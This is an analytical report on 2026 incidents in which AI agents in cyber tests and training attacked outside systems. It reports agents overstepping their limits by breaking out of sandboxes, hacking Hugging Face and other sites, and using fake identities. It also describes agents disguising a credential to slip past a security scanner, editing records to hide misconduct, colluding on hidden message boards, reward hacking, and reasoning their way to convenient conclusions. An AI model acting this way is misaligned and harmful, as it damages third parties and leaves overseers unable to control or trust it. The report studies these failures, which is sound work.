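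Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows how the agent responded when someone warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, then planned to post an endorsement from its second account a few minutes later so that it would look like independent feedback. Afterwards, it thanked the second account for its "independent verification". AISI says the agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A maintainer refused the change. The diagram's timeline covers 34.5 hours.

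AISI found no resulting harm. The agent came closest to a successful intrusion when an outsider who was suspicious of its code opened it in an isolated environment, briefly giving the agent access to that environment. AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended more on alert people than on any technical barrier. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. On the day of discovery, it cut off all its users' access to the models under test and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

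On 30 July, two days after these runs ended, Anthropic suggested that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had told it the truth about its internet access. At AISI, the same model, Mythos 5, had open internet access and still attacked strangers. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's suggestion, because the agent may still have believed that the project was part of the exercise. The cover-up doesn't settle what the agent believed, because an agent that thought the maintainers were simulated people might have lied to them just as readily. Anthropic has been studying what its models believed by rerunning them with targeted changes to the environment.

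Sol did much less, and some of it depended on another agent's work. A Mythos 5 agent had posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents followed them. Sol found a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public and used it to look for a way into the range. It also opened accounts with outside internet services. In its second unsanctioned action, Sol exposed a server holding attack code to the public internet. The code was meant for software inside the range, the set-up did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

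### An escape without a hacking test

All these models were instructed to hack something, but the model in an earlier OpenAI case was not. On 20 July, the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes the limited internal use of a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

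OpenAI had set the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at this point. This model spent an hour looking for a flaw, found one and submitted its result.

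OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

The submission did not harm GitHub, and the model attacked only OpenAI's own sandbox, so the case is much less serious than a break-in at an unrelated company. But it fits poorly with Mitchell's explanation that an AI system hacks because someone asks it to. OpenAI had asked for a better way to train a language model, and the model broke through a security barrier to deliver the result to a place OpenAI had ruled out.

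On another problem, the model also tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model, retrained it and added new monitoring. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

### Agents on a German wiki

Outsiders discovered the next OpenAI case. In late August, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by agents. They told Reuters that they had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The group's own report gives a figure of about 18,000 posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that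 the agents used 3,700 different names over six weeks, while Fortune (2026) gives the period as roughly two months.

The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI confirmed the incident. The agents had been using the wiki as a message board to share answers and discuss ways around their sandbox. This resembles the board that OpenAI's agents built inside Artifactory, but OpenAI says the two episodes are unrelated. The researchers describe the test as a web research task, whereas Ars Technica thought it was probably a test of hacking ability.

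Muncaster writes that the agents "hijacked" the wiki, but that word may be too strong. Anyone can edit DseWiki, so the agents did not need to break in to post there. Some posts discussed ways to attack the site and impersonate its moderators, which is worrying but does not show that an attack took place. On present evidence, the agents misused someone else's website, but it is doubtful that they attacked it.

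Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that the misuse still took DseWiki's operator hours to clean up. He also said that OpenAI had not contacted him. Reuters reported at least ten additional sites, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported at least twelve. Volunteers were still finding others when Axios published *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) on 10 September, so neither figure is final.

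OpenAI responded that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like a traditional security incident, and promised to propose one. But a reporting standard helps only with misbehaviour a lab has noticed. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Muncaster that thousands of messages had accumulated on a public website before independent researchers worked out what was happening.

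### The cases compared

OpenAI's two sandbox escapes are the only known cases of an agent breaking through a barrier to reach the internet. Few of the targets raised the alarm. Hugging Face did, and people around the open-source project recognised the malicious code, but AISI discovered the agent behind it through its own alert.

In the table, "off" means that the lab or tester had disabled or reduced the deployment safeguards.

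| Date of activity | Model | Path to the internet | Safeguards | Target | Who detected it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Open path in the test environment | Not stated | A third party's machine | Anthropic, in a widened review | Administrator access; credentials and one person's data read |
| April 2026 or later | Claude Opus 4.7 | Left open in Irregular's test | Off | Company with the fictional target's name | Anthropic, in its July review | Credentials taken; access to several hundred database rows |
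| April 2026 or later | Claude Mythos 5 | Left open in Irregular's test | Off | PyPI users, including a security company | Anthropic, in its July review | Malicious code ran on 15 systems; security company breached |
| April 2026 or later | Anthropic research model | Left open in Irregular's test | Off | One company, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Anthropic, in its July review | Web application breached; model then stopped |
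| Not stated; disclosed 20 July | OpenAI long-running model | Flaw in OpenAI's sandbox | Not stated | OpenAI's sandbox; result posted to GitHub | OpenAI, during monitored internal use | Unauthorised publication |
| 7–13 July 2026 | OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero-day in the package intermediary | Off | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and other outside accounts | Hugging Face | Source code, credentials and test data taken; machines rebuilt |
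| Not stated; reported to OpenAI 29 July | Unnamed OpenAI model | Left open in Irregular's test | Off | Website with the fictional target's name | Irregular | Site breached and operated with found credentials |
| 25–28 July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Opened deliberately by AISI | Off | Open-source project, its maintainers and outside services | AISI's security team | None found, apart from brief access to an outsider's isolated environment |
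| Not stated; disclosed 5 August | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Left open in Irregular's test | Not stated | Unnamed company | Not stated | Company breached; internal systems reportedly changed |
| Six weeks to two months; reported 4 September | Unnamed OpenAI models | Not stated | Not stated | DseWiki and at least ten other sites | Outside researchers | Thousands of unwanted posts; hours of cleaning up |

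## Why do models attack systems nobody told them to attack?

In most of the well-documented cases, the agent was stuck before it attacked anyone. Many of OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved, several of Anthropic's models could not reach their fictional targets, and the agent at AISI was struggling with a hard cyber range. But a stuck agent can also give up and report the problem. Researchers disagree about why these agents attacked instead, and the answer affects whether a lab should repair a badly sealed sandbox or change a model whose training was at fault.

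### Training that rewarded forbidden routes

Labs train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The grader often checks only the result, so training can also reinforce reward hacking, which is when an agent earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

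OpenAI found examples in the training of the models that attacked Hugging Face. It had asked one agent to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and studying the outputs. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden library and copied the code into its answer. The grader rewarded this agent, as well as another that had to publish a post with a particular time on it through an interface that had no way to set the time. The second agent discovered that its browser had far more power over the machine than it needed, took full control of the machine and changed the time.

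OpenAI then searched the reasoning its models had written during past training. Cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident, though most of it was mild, such as looking up an answer on a public website. Probing of systems outside the task had also become more common over the part of one run where OpenAI tracked it. Reward may have taught the models to probe, which would explain the increase. But models also become more capable during training, so they may have probed more because they had learned how.

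Training may also teach models a general habit of looking for whatever the grader rewards, in addition to specific tricks. That habit can earn reward across many tasks, not just in the one faulty task that a given trick exploits. The July agents' focus on the scorer fits this idea but does not prove it. OpenAI reports having patched most of the reward hacks it has seen, but patching individual tricks would do little to remove a general habit.

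### Impossible tasks and long runs

No model has produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, despite many attempts. According to OpenAI, these tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

That 93 per cent averages about 0.47 per cent for each of the 198 unsolved tasks, and the remaining 7 per cent averages 0.01 per cent for each of the 700 solved tasks. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

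This does not prove that impossible tasks caused the attack. Some of the 198 may be possible but very hard. If the correct answers to the other 700 were genuine, at most 22 per cent of the tasks are impossible, below the 30 to 40 per cent estimate that Wijk and colleagues cite. Agents that solved their tasks probably stopped early, so they had less time to find the board. Most agents with unsolved tasks also seem never to have used it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it spread them evenly over the tasks, more than 4,000 had an unsolved one, but only about 1,200 agents posted on the board.

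OpenAI also gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the board, and they rarely gave up. OpenAI wants this persistence because customers need models that can keep working on hard problems.

OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. "Rare" is difficult to accept because OpenAI's own records include an earlier attempt on 8 May, two months before the attack. An agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files that it could not open without internet access. After reasoning for a long time, it tried and failed to exploit Artifactory to get online, although nobody had asked it to hack anything.

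Anthropic ran an experiment that gives stronger evidence about the effect of impossible tasks. Its internal research model had been working normally until the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. Anthropic restarted the model from different points in the original transcript and added an instruction that, if a fault made the task impossible, it could end the task without penalty by giving a valid reason. The model quit within four turns in every replay that began just after it lost its target, but within ten turns in only 40 per cent of those that began later, while it was reasoning about whether the internet was real.

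For that model, then, much of the danger came from having no way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort eight times before it attacked. But letting models stop would not prevent every attack, because some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

### How the agents found one another

OpenAI trains its frontier models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It found that, in rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels when the tool was off. Typically, one agent wrote notes in a shared system, as a memory aid or to test the system. Another agent found the notes, inferred that it was not alone and replied. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run used to produce the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication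 stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

Agents began using Artifactory as a message board in the same way. On 12 May an agent in training needed a missing protein database file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day, and over time they built up a board. OpenAI was training the research model while agents could use Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach the internet, so by July the model had had a chance to learn both uses. When OpenAI replaced Artifactory and restricted what agents could do there, the agents found another way to leave notes.

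Many agents expressed delight in their reasoning when they found the July message board. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The board was useful because the agents all expected to face the same scorer, so a trick that fooled it for one could work for all. Wijk and colleagues describe agents with identical tasks forming teams. They also describe a coordinator that sent out hundreds of assignments, parts of which other agents passed on. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

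Some agents risked failing their own tests to help the others. Many of them thought they had already spoiled their chances, so taking the risk wasn't necessarily a sign of loyalty. They believed that an agent that had seen its flag by an illegitimate route would fail even if it later appeared to earn the flag properly. They called such agents "poisoned". Poisoned agents, which had less to lose, ran some of the risky experiments.

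Contact between agents made the Hugging Face attack much larger and better informed. But agents can attack without it, since each of Anthropic's runs involved one agent working alone.

### Were they after the answers or the scorer?

OpenAI said the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly about "understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys".

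Their main evidence is that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, and one confirmed the method against a real target. From then on they could produce the flag for any of their tasks. But from reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without using the specified flaw, so they did not simply submit the flags. Instead, they wanted to learn exactly how the scorer worked so that they could stage a legitimate-looking solution or tamper with the evidence. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work.

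The agents attacked Hugging Face to get around a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not implemented. They could have submitted their flags and passed.

OpenAI's version also has some support, since agents asked for public material about the tests and reasoned that Hugging Face might host solutions. With hundreds of participants, both motives were probably present. But Wijk and colleagues better explain why the attack continued for days after the agents had a general method for producing flags. In its own review, OpenAI also found models trying to erase or alter their outputs to hide how they had obtained a flag.

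Keeping solutions off the internet would remove one motive for such attacks, but it would do little to stop agents that are trying to defeat the check on their conduct.

### Did Anthropic's models think everything was simulated?

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access and had asked them to break into something, and realistic targets are normal in such tests. A model that trusted the prompt would, "arguably reasonably", treat anything it could reach as part of the exercise. On this account, the models behaved acceptably given what they believed, and the people who had left the network open were at fault.

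If that is right, a model should stop when it learns that its target is real. But Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real in all four of its runs and carried on. Anthropic has since reported that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Opus 4.7 might have attacked because it wrongly believed it had permission, though a false belief about the internet can't explain this. It assumed that the company was in scope because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the fictional target's name. When Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It almost never raised the question of authorisation unprompted. A human tester who found that the target was a real business would be expected to ask, so the model was at fault for not asking, even though the open network made the harm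 possible.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind about the wider claim too. It regretted relying "solely on what Claude said it believed" and ran several tests on the case of Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package.

In one test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the original run separately. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be evidence that the systems were real. During the original run, the model had clearly interpreted incoming evidence that way only three times, or about 1 per cent of the time. It could recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the attack.

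Anthropic also replayed the transcript from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, with edits that made the internet look more obviously real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the sandbox in around 45 per cent. Mythos 5 gave up its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of the replays.

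The model's own recent activity also seems to have made it more likely to continue. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder to stay within scope was the last thing it had read, but 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, now looks more like luck than care. When Anthropic replayed the run from near that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. Whether the model believed the target was real did matter here, because it stopped every time Anthropic inserted a statement that the target was real into its reasoning.

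Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. The replays are limited evidence because they start in the middle of a run, so the model continues from its earlier misconduct, and because AI graders classified most of the results. But several different methods support this explanation, and the company had no commercial reason to prefer it to its first one.

Anthropic found no single root cause for the bias. Biased reasoning appeared in its training runs but did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that reward directly taught it. More alignment training reduced the biased reasoning.

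### How AISI replayed its own incident

AISI had not told its agents that they were offline, so its incident is another useful test of the false-belief explanation. AISI's first report listed the lack of specific limits on what the agent could do online as one cause. AISI had not thought such limits clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

In October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point at which Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to the open-source project. In long runs, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The original summary used misleading words such as "persona" for real people. The researchers made the wording neutral, then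 added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real.

The researchers had the model continue from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns, with another AI model inventing the replies so that nothing reached the internet. They separately asked the model being tested whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope. They ran 225 continuations per model, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

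With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking when it resumed the task, and with all 16 clarifications it attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, but it still did in three of 25 runs.

Other models had the same inconsistency to a lesser degree. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. Opus 5.5 did not attack. The finding depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the inconsistency was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

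Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90 per cent of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep one. Mythos 5 also sometimes argued that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a responsible exercise would never direct it to target one. This assumes that the exercise had directed it to target the maintainer.

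All these bad arguments led to conclusions that let the attack continue, whereas some ordinary mistakes would probably have led to stopping it. Mythos 5 also made such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They admit that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they don't know the details of the training.

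To test whether the incident was a one-off, they also built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, so the agent was already stuck. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main explanation in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
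|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

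GPT-5.5's clean record offers limited reassurance, because a more capable model might get past the obstacles that stopped it. Opus 4.8 reached its reasoning limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with a higher one. GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge because it correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

The newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is better behaviour rather than better recognition of tests.

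Anthropic published its own study of the AISI incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, so the behaviour was not confined to the one agent responsible for most of the actions. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) also reports a finding of severe overreach and dishonesty.

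This is harsher than Anthropic's September conclusion about its own incidents, where it found no attempt to conceal evidence. At AISI, the same model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The two October studies agree, but they are not fully independent because AISI and Anthropic shared findings as they worked. AISI is giving METR access for a separate review.

### Misaligned, badly contained or rogue?

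The test conditions mattered. Willison wrote that the attacks at AISI were "entirely unsurprising" to him, given the open internet access and the filters being off. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents working on ExploitGym could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the standing instructions and software of its released products.

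But models behave very differently under the same conditions. In AISI's simulated challenges, every model had its filters off and a route to outsiders, yet the rate at which they tried to deliver malicious code ranged from zero to 60 per cent. Some models recognised that they were being tested, but even allowing for that, the difference seems too large for the conditions alone to explain.

The labs no longer treat containment and alignment as competing explanations. Anthropic blames both, and OpenAI described its agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Each incident in which an agent broke into someone else's system required both a gap in containment and a model that would exploit it. Closing the gap is usually quicker, but it doesn't change the model's tendency to exploit the next one someone leaves in the network by mistake.

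"Going rogue" is a poorer description because it suggests that a model has turned against its makers for reasons of its own. TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* is a typical headline. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in its own incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues also think Mythos 5 was most likely trying to complete its task, though they say motives are difficult to analyse.

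The phrase "going rogue" is easier to defend if it means only that an agent knowingly exceeded its authority, as OpenAI's agents did when they joined an attack they recognised as out of scope. But "going" implies a sudden change, and OpenAI's training records show that agents earned rewards for smaller violations months before they reached Hugging Face.

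## Are these attacks becoming more frequent?

Nobody has published a count of unsanctioned attacks over time. Many of the disclosures since July 2026 came from people who started searching after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, so the apparent surge may not reflect a rise in attacks. There is better evidence on human-directed attacks. Early in 2026 experts still doubted that agents could reliably carry out a whole attack, but by October security firms had documented campaigns in which agents carried out most of the steps. Human-directed attacks of this kind have almost certainly increased, though no one knows by how much.

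### When the incidents happened and when they came to light

Suppose agents attack two outside systems every month and nobody notices. In July one case becomes public, and the labs search six months of logs. Newspapers then report a dozen attacks within a few weeks, although the number of attacks per month never changed.

Anthropic searched for cases only after OpenAI's announcement, and the victims it reached had noticed nothing. Without that announcement, the cases from April onwards that Anthropic disclosed in July might have stayed secret.

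Others have since found more cases. According to Willison, who keeps a running list on his blog, outside researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis and had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts.

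In May, Google's Gemini models broke into three companies during a test that Irregular ran. Google knew by July but confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, because The Wall Street Journal had asked about them. It explained that the models had done no harm and had stopped each time they determined that the company was real. Anthropic had published a similar case, in which the research model stopped on its own. Two labs with identical incidents can therefore have quite different public records.

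Some incidents also fall outside the tests that labs searched first. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that holds Medicare statistics. A search limited to hacking tests would have missed this incident because the agent was researching public spending on medicines (Mitchell, 2026, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*). OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no sign it had reached patients' personal details. *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the agent accessed non-public files as well as public ones. The case became public in September, and *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay.

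The table lists only incidents for which at least an approximate date of the activity is public. It leaves out Meta's case and several others.

| Activity | Incident | Became public | Delay from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Early Claude Opus 4.6, a third party's machine | 9 September | About 8 months |
| April or later | Three other Anthropic models, one organisation each | 30 July | Up to about 4 months |
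| May | Google's Gemini, three companies | 18 September | About 4 months |
| May | OpenAI agents, RubyGems | September | About 4 months |
| From 11 May | OpenAI agents, DseWiki and other wikis | 4 September | Almost 4 months |
| From 12 May | OpenAI agents, Wikimedia sites | Early October | Almost 5 months |
| June | OpenAI agent, Medicare statistics site | Late September | About 3 months |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 16 July | 8 days |
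| 25–28 July | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's test | Early August | About 10 days |

The rows cover 13 incidents if each company that Anthropic's and Google's models broke into counts as one. September has the most incidents by date of disclosure (seven), and May has the most by date of activity (at least six). The monthly count does not rise steadily by either date.

*Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*, published by the think tank CNAS on 27 July 2026, described the Hugging Face attack as the first publicly known incident of its kind. All 13 incidents in the table had begun by then, but the public knew of only one.

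The May cluster may also have only a few causes. All three Google break-ins came from Irregular's tests. The other three May incidents involved OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had started a training run for an experimental model on 7 May, according to the timeline Willison took from a company presentation. His best guess is that the agents on Wikimedia's sites belonged to the same group as those on the other wikis, or a similar one.

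At least nine of the break-ins disclosed so far came from Irregular's test environments: four by Anthropic's models, three by Google's, and one each by OpenAI's and Meta's. Because they share one supplier, they are better evidence about Irregular's set-up than about how often agents attack in general.

None of the dated incidents began after July. This may be because Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models. But most of the incidents that nobody noticed at the time took three months or more to come to light, so a similar one from October might still be secret in December. Epidemiologists correct for the same problem in counts of recent infections by using the usual reporting delay, but thirteen incidents with such different delays are too few for that correction.

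### Two rates that cannot be compared

Only Anthropic and AISI have published both the number of unsanctioned attacks they found and the number of runs they searched. Anthropic's July review found attacks in six of 141,006 runs, or about 4.3 per 100,000. Because six is a small count, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000 (the 95 per cent interval). Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the six runs as independent, when four of them were attempts at the same test and hit the same company. Counting three incidents instead of six runs gives 2.1 per 100,000.

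The fourth incident can't simply be added to the total because it came from transcripts that the July review didn't cover. Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts also included training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

There are now seven known runs in 481 million transcripts, or about 1.5 per 100 million, which is nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts from settings where an attack was much less likely or even impossible, not because the models had become any safer.

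AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. This is about 1,900 times Anthropic's July rate, but the two organisations were measuring different things. The difference therefore does not show that such actions became more frequent between spring, when Anthropic's cases occurred, and late July, when AISI's did.

AISI gave every agent open internet access. Anthropic's figure covers runs in which Claude could have obtained access, and the company says most of its cyber evaluations are not connected to the internet. An agent that can't reach the internet can't attack outside systems, even if it tries.

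The tasks were different too. AISI used only two cyber ranges, and some of its runs had the faulty prompt. Anthropic's total covers a much wider collection of tests. Attacks usually began after an agent got stuck, which probably never happened to many of the agents in Anthropic's tests.

AISI's overall rate also depends heavily on which models it tested and how many runs it gave each. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, with an interval of about 11 to 35 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 combined runs. Without Mythos 5, the overall rate would have been one in 79, or 1.3 per cent.

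The two organisations also counted different events. Anthropic counted cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to someone else's system, while AISI counted unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including failed ones. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's total might be one (the brief access to an outsider's isolated environment) or zero.

AISI's rate is also likely to be unusually high, because AISI chose to examine this evaluation after a security alert went off during it. AISI says it already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations. Anthropic's search had less of this selection bias but was more likely to miss cases, since it relied on AI agents to go through a huge number of transcripts, while AISI combined automated scanning with expert analysis of only 122 runs.

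### Is there any series over time?

AISI's tests come closest to a before-and-after comparison. In December 2025, the UK government wrote in its first report on trends in frontier AI that no model in these tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". About seven months later, in July, two models showed such behaviour. This suggests a real change, but AISI caught the July case only through its general security system and may have missed earlier ones. It is now auditing its past evaluations, and if it finds no earlier cases, the evidence for a real change will be much stronger.

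Anthropic's history also suggests that these attacks are becoming more frequent. It has run cyber evaluations since February 2025, and its earliest known incident dates from January 2026. If the wider search covered the first tests, Anthropic went almost a year without a serious case. Earlier models may have been too weak to break into anything, or they may never have been given a test that someone had accidentally left open.

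OpenAI's figures on probing and unauthorised messages track unsanctioned agent behaviour over time, but only in one model during its training. They are evidence about how that model developed, and can't establish whether attacks on outsiders became more common from month to month.

Anthropic recreated a misconfigured hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, and tested different models on it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's simulated challenges, the newer Claude models were also much less likely to attack.

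The total number of attacks can rise even as attacks per run fall. The expected total is the number of agent runs, times the share of runs that can reach outside systems, times the chance that an agent in such a run attacks. If that chance fell from 80 to 30 per cent while the number of runs that can reach outside systems tripled, there would be about an eighth more attacks. The number of publicly known attacks also depends on how often someone notices and reports them. No lab has published all of these quantities for two comparable periods.

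Willison's list is the nearest thing to a public tally. He created a tag for accidental cyberattacks on 5 August, and by 10 October it had 20 posts. Several of them concern the Hugging Face attack, so the number of posts isn't a count of incidents. The latest quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, which was unwelcome but not really a break-in. The list helps with finding cases, but it can't be used to calculate a rate.

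### Attacks that people direct

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a suspected Chinese state campaign against about 30 organisations. People directed the attacks, but Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A few months later, the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, found that AI still could not reliably run a whole attack without people. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group told TechInformed that this "doesn't remove the risk", since attackers were already using AI to find flaws and develop ways to exploit them.

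In May 2026, Google stopped a group of hackers who had used AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw (O'Brien, 2026, *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw*). This is serious misuse, but it doesn't show that an agent ran the operation. Any count of AI-assisted attacks will include many in which a person did most of the work.

*What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) has the largest published count. It classifies the techniques tried by users of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this but included only the cases with enough detail to study, so the total doesn't measure how frequent attacks are. Many of these users may also have asked a model for help with only a single step, rather than having it carry out an attack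 autonomously.

Even monthly ban counts would be hard to interpret. Bans could go up because more criminals used Claude, because Claude had more users, or because Anthropic got better at catching them. They could go down if attackers moved to open-weight models, which people can run without any company monitoring them.

The best-documented campaign of the autumn used both kinds of model. It began on 25 September, when one hacker sent agents against more than 1,200 websites. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reports that the agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies while a security researcher watched. According to Forlini, the victims included the farm equipment maker Deere, and the agents ran on DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code and cost about $5,000. That is roughly $4 for each site attempted and $50 for each company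 breached, not counting the hacker's time.

The finding came from Norforge, an AI security firm. Slashdot's *A Hacker Broke Into John Deere, SharkNinja* (2026) says Norforge reported that the agents mostly operated on their own. Most of the targets were online stores. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) notes that Reuters could not determine whether the hacker had stolen any data.

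The campaign also shows that the number of attacks depends on what is counted. Counting operators gives one attack, counting victims gives more than 100, and counting attempts gives over 1,200. At Hugging Face, by contrast, about 700 agents attacked a single company. One person with $5,000 could raise a statistic on "AI attacks" a hundredfold. That increase might fairly describe the danger to small online shops, but it would be a poor measure of how many people had adopted the method.

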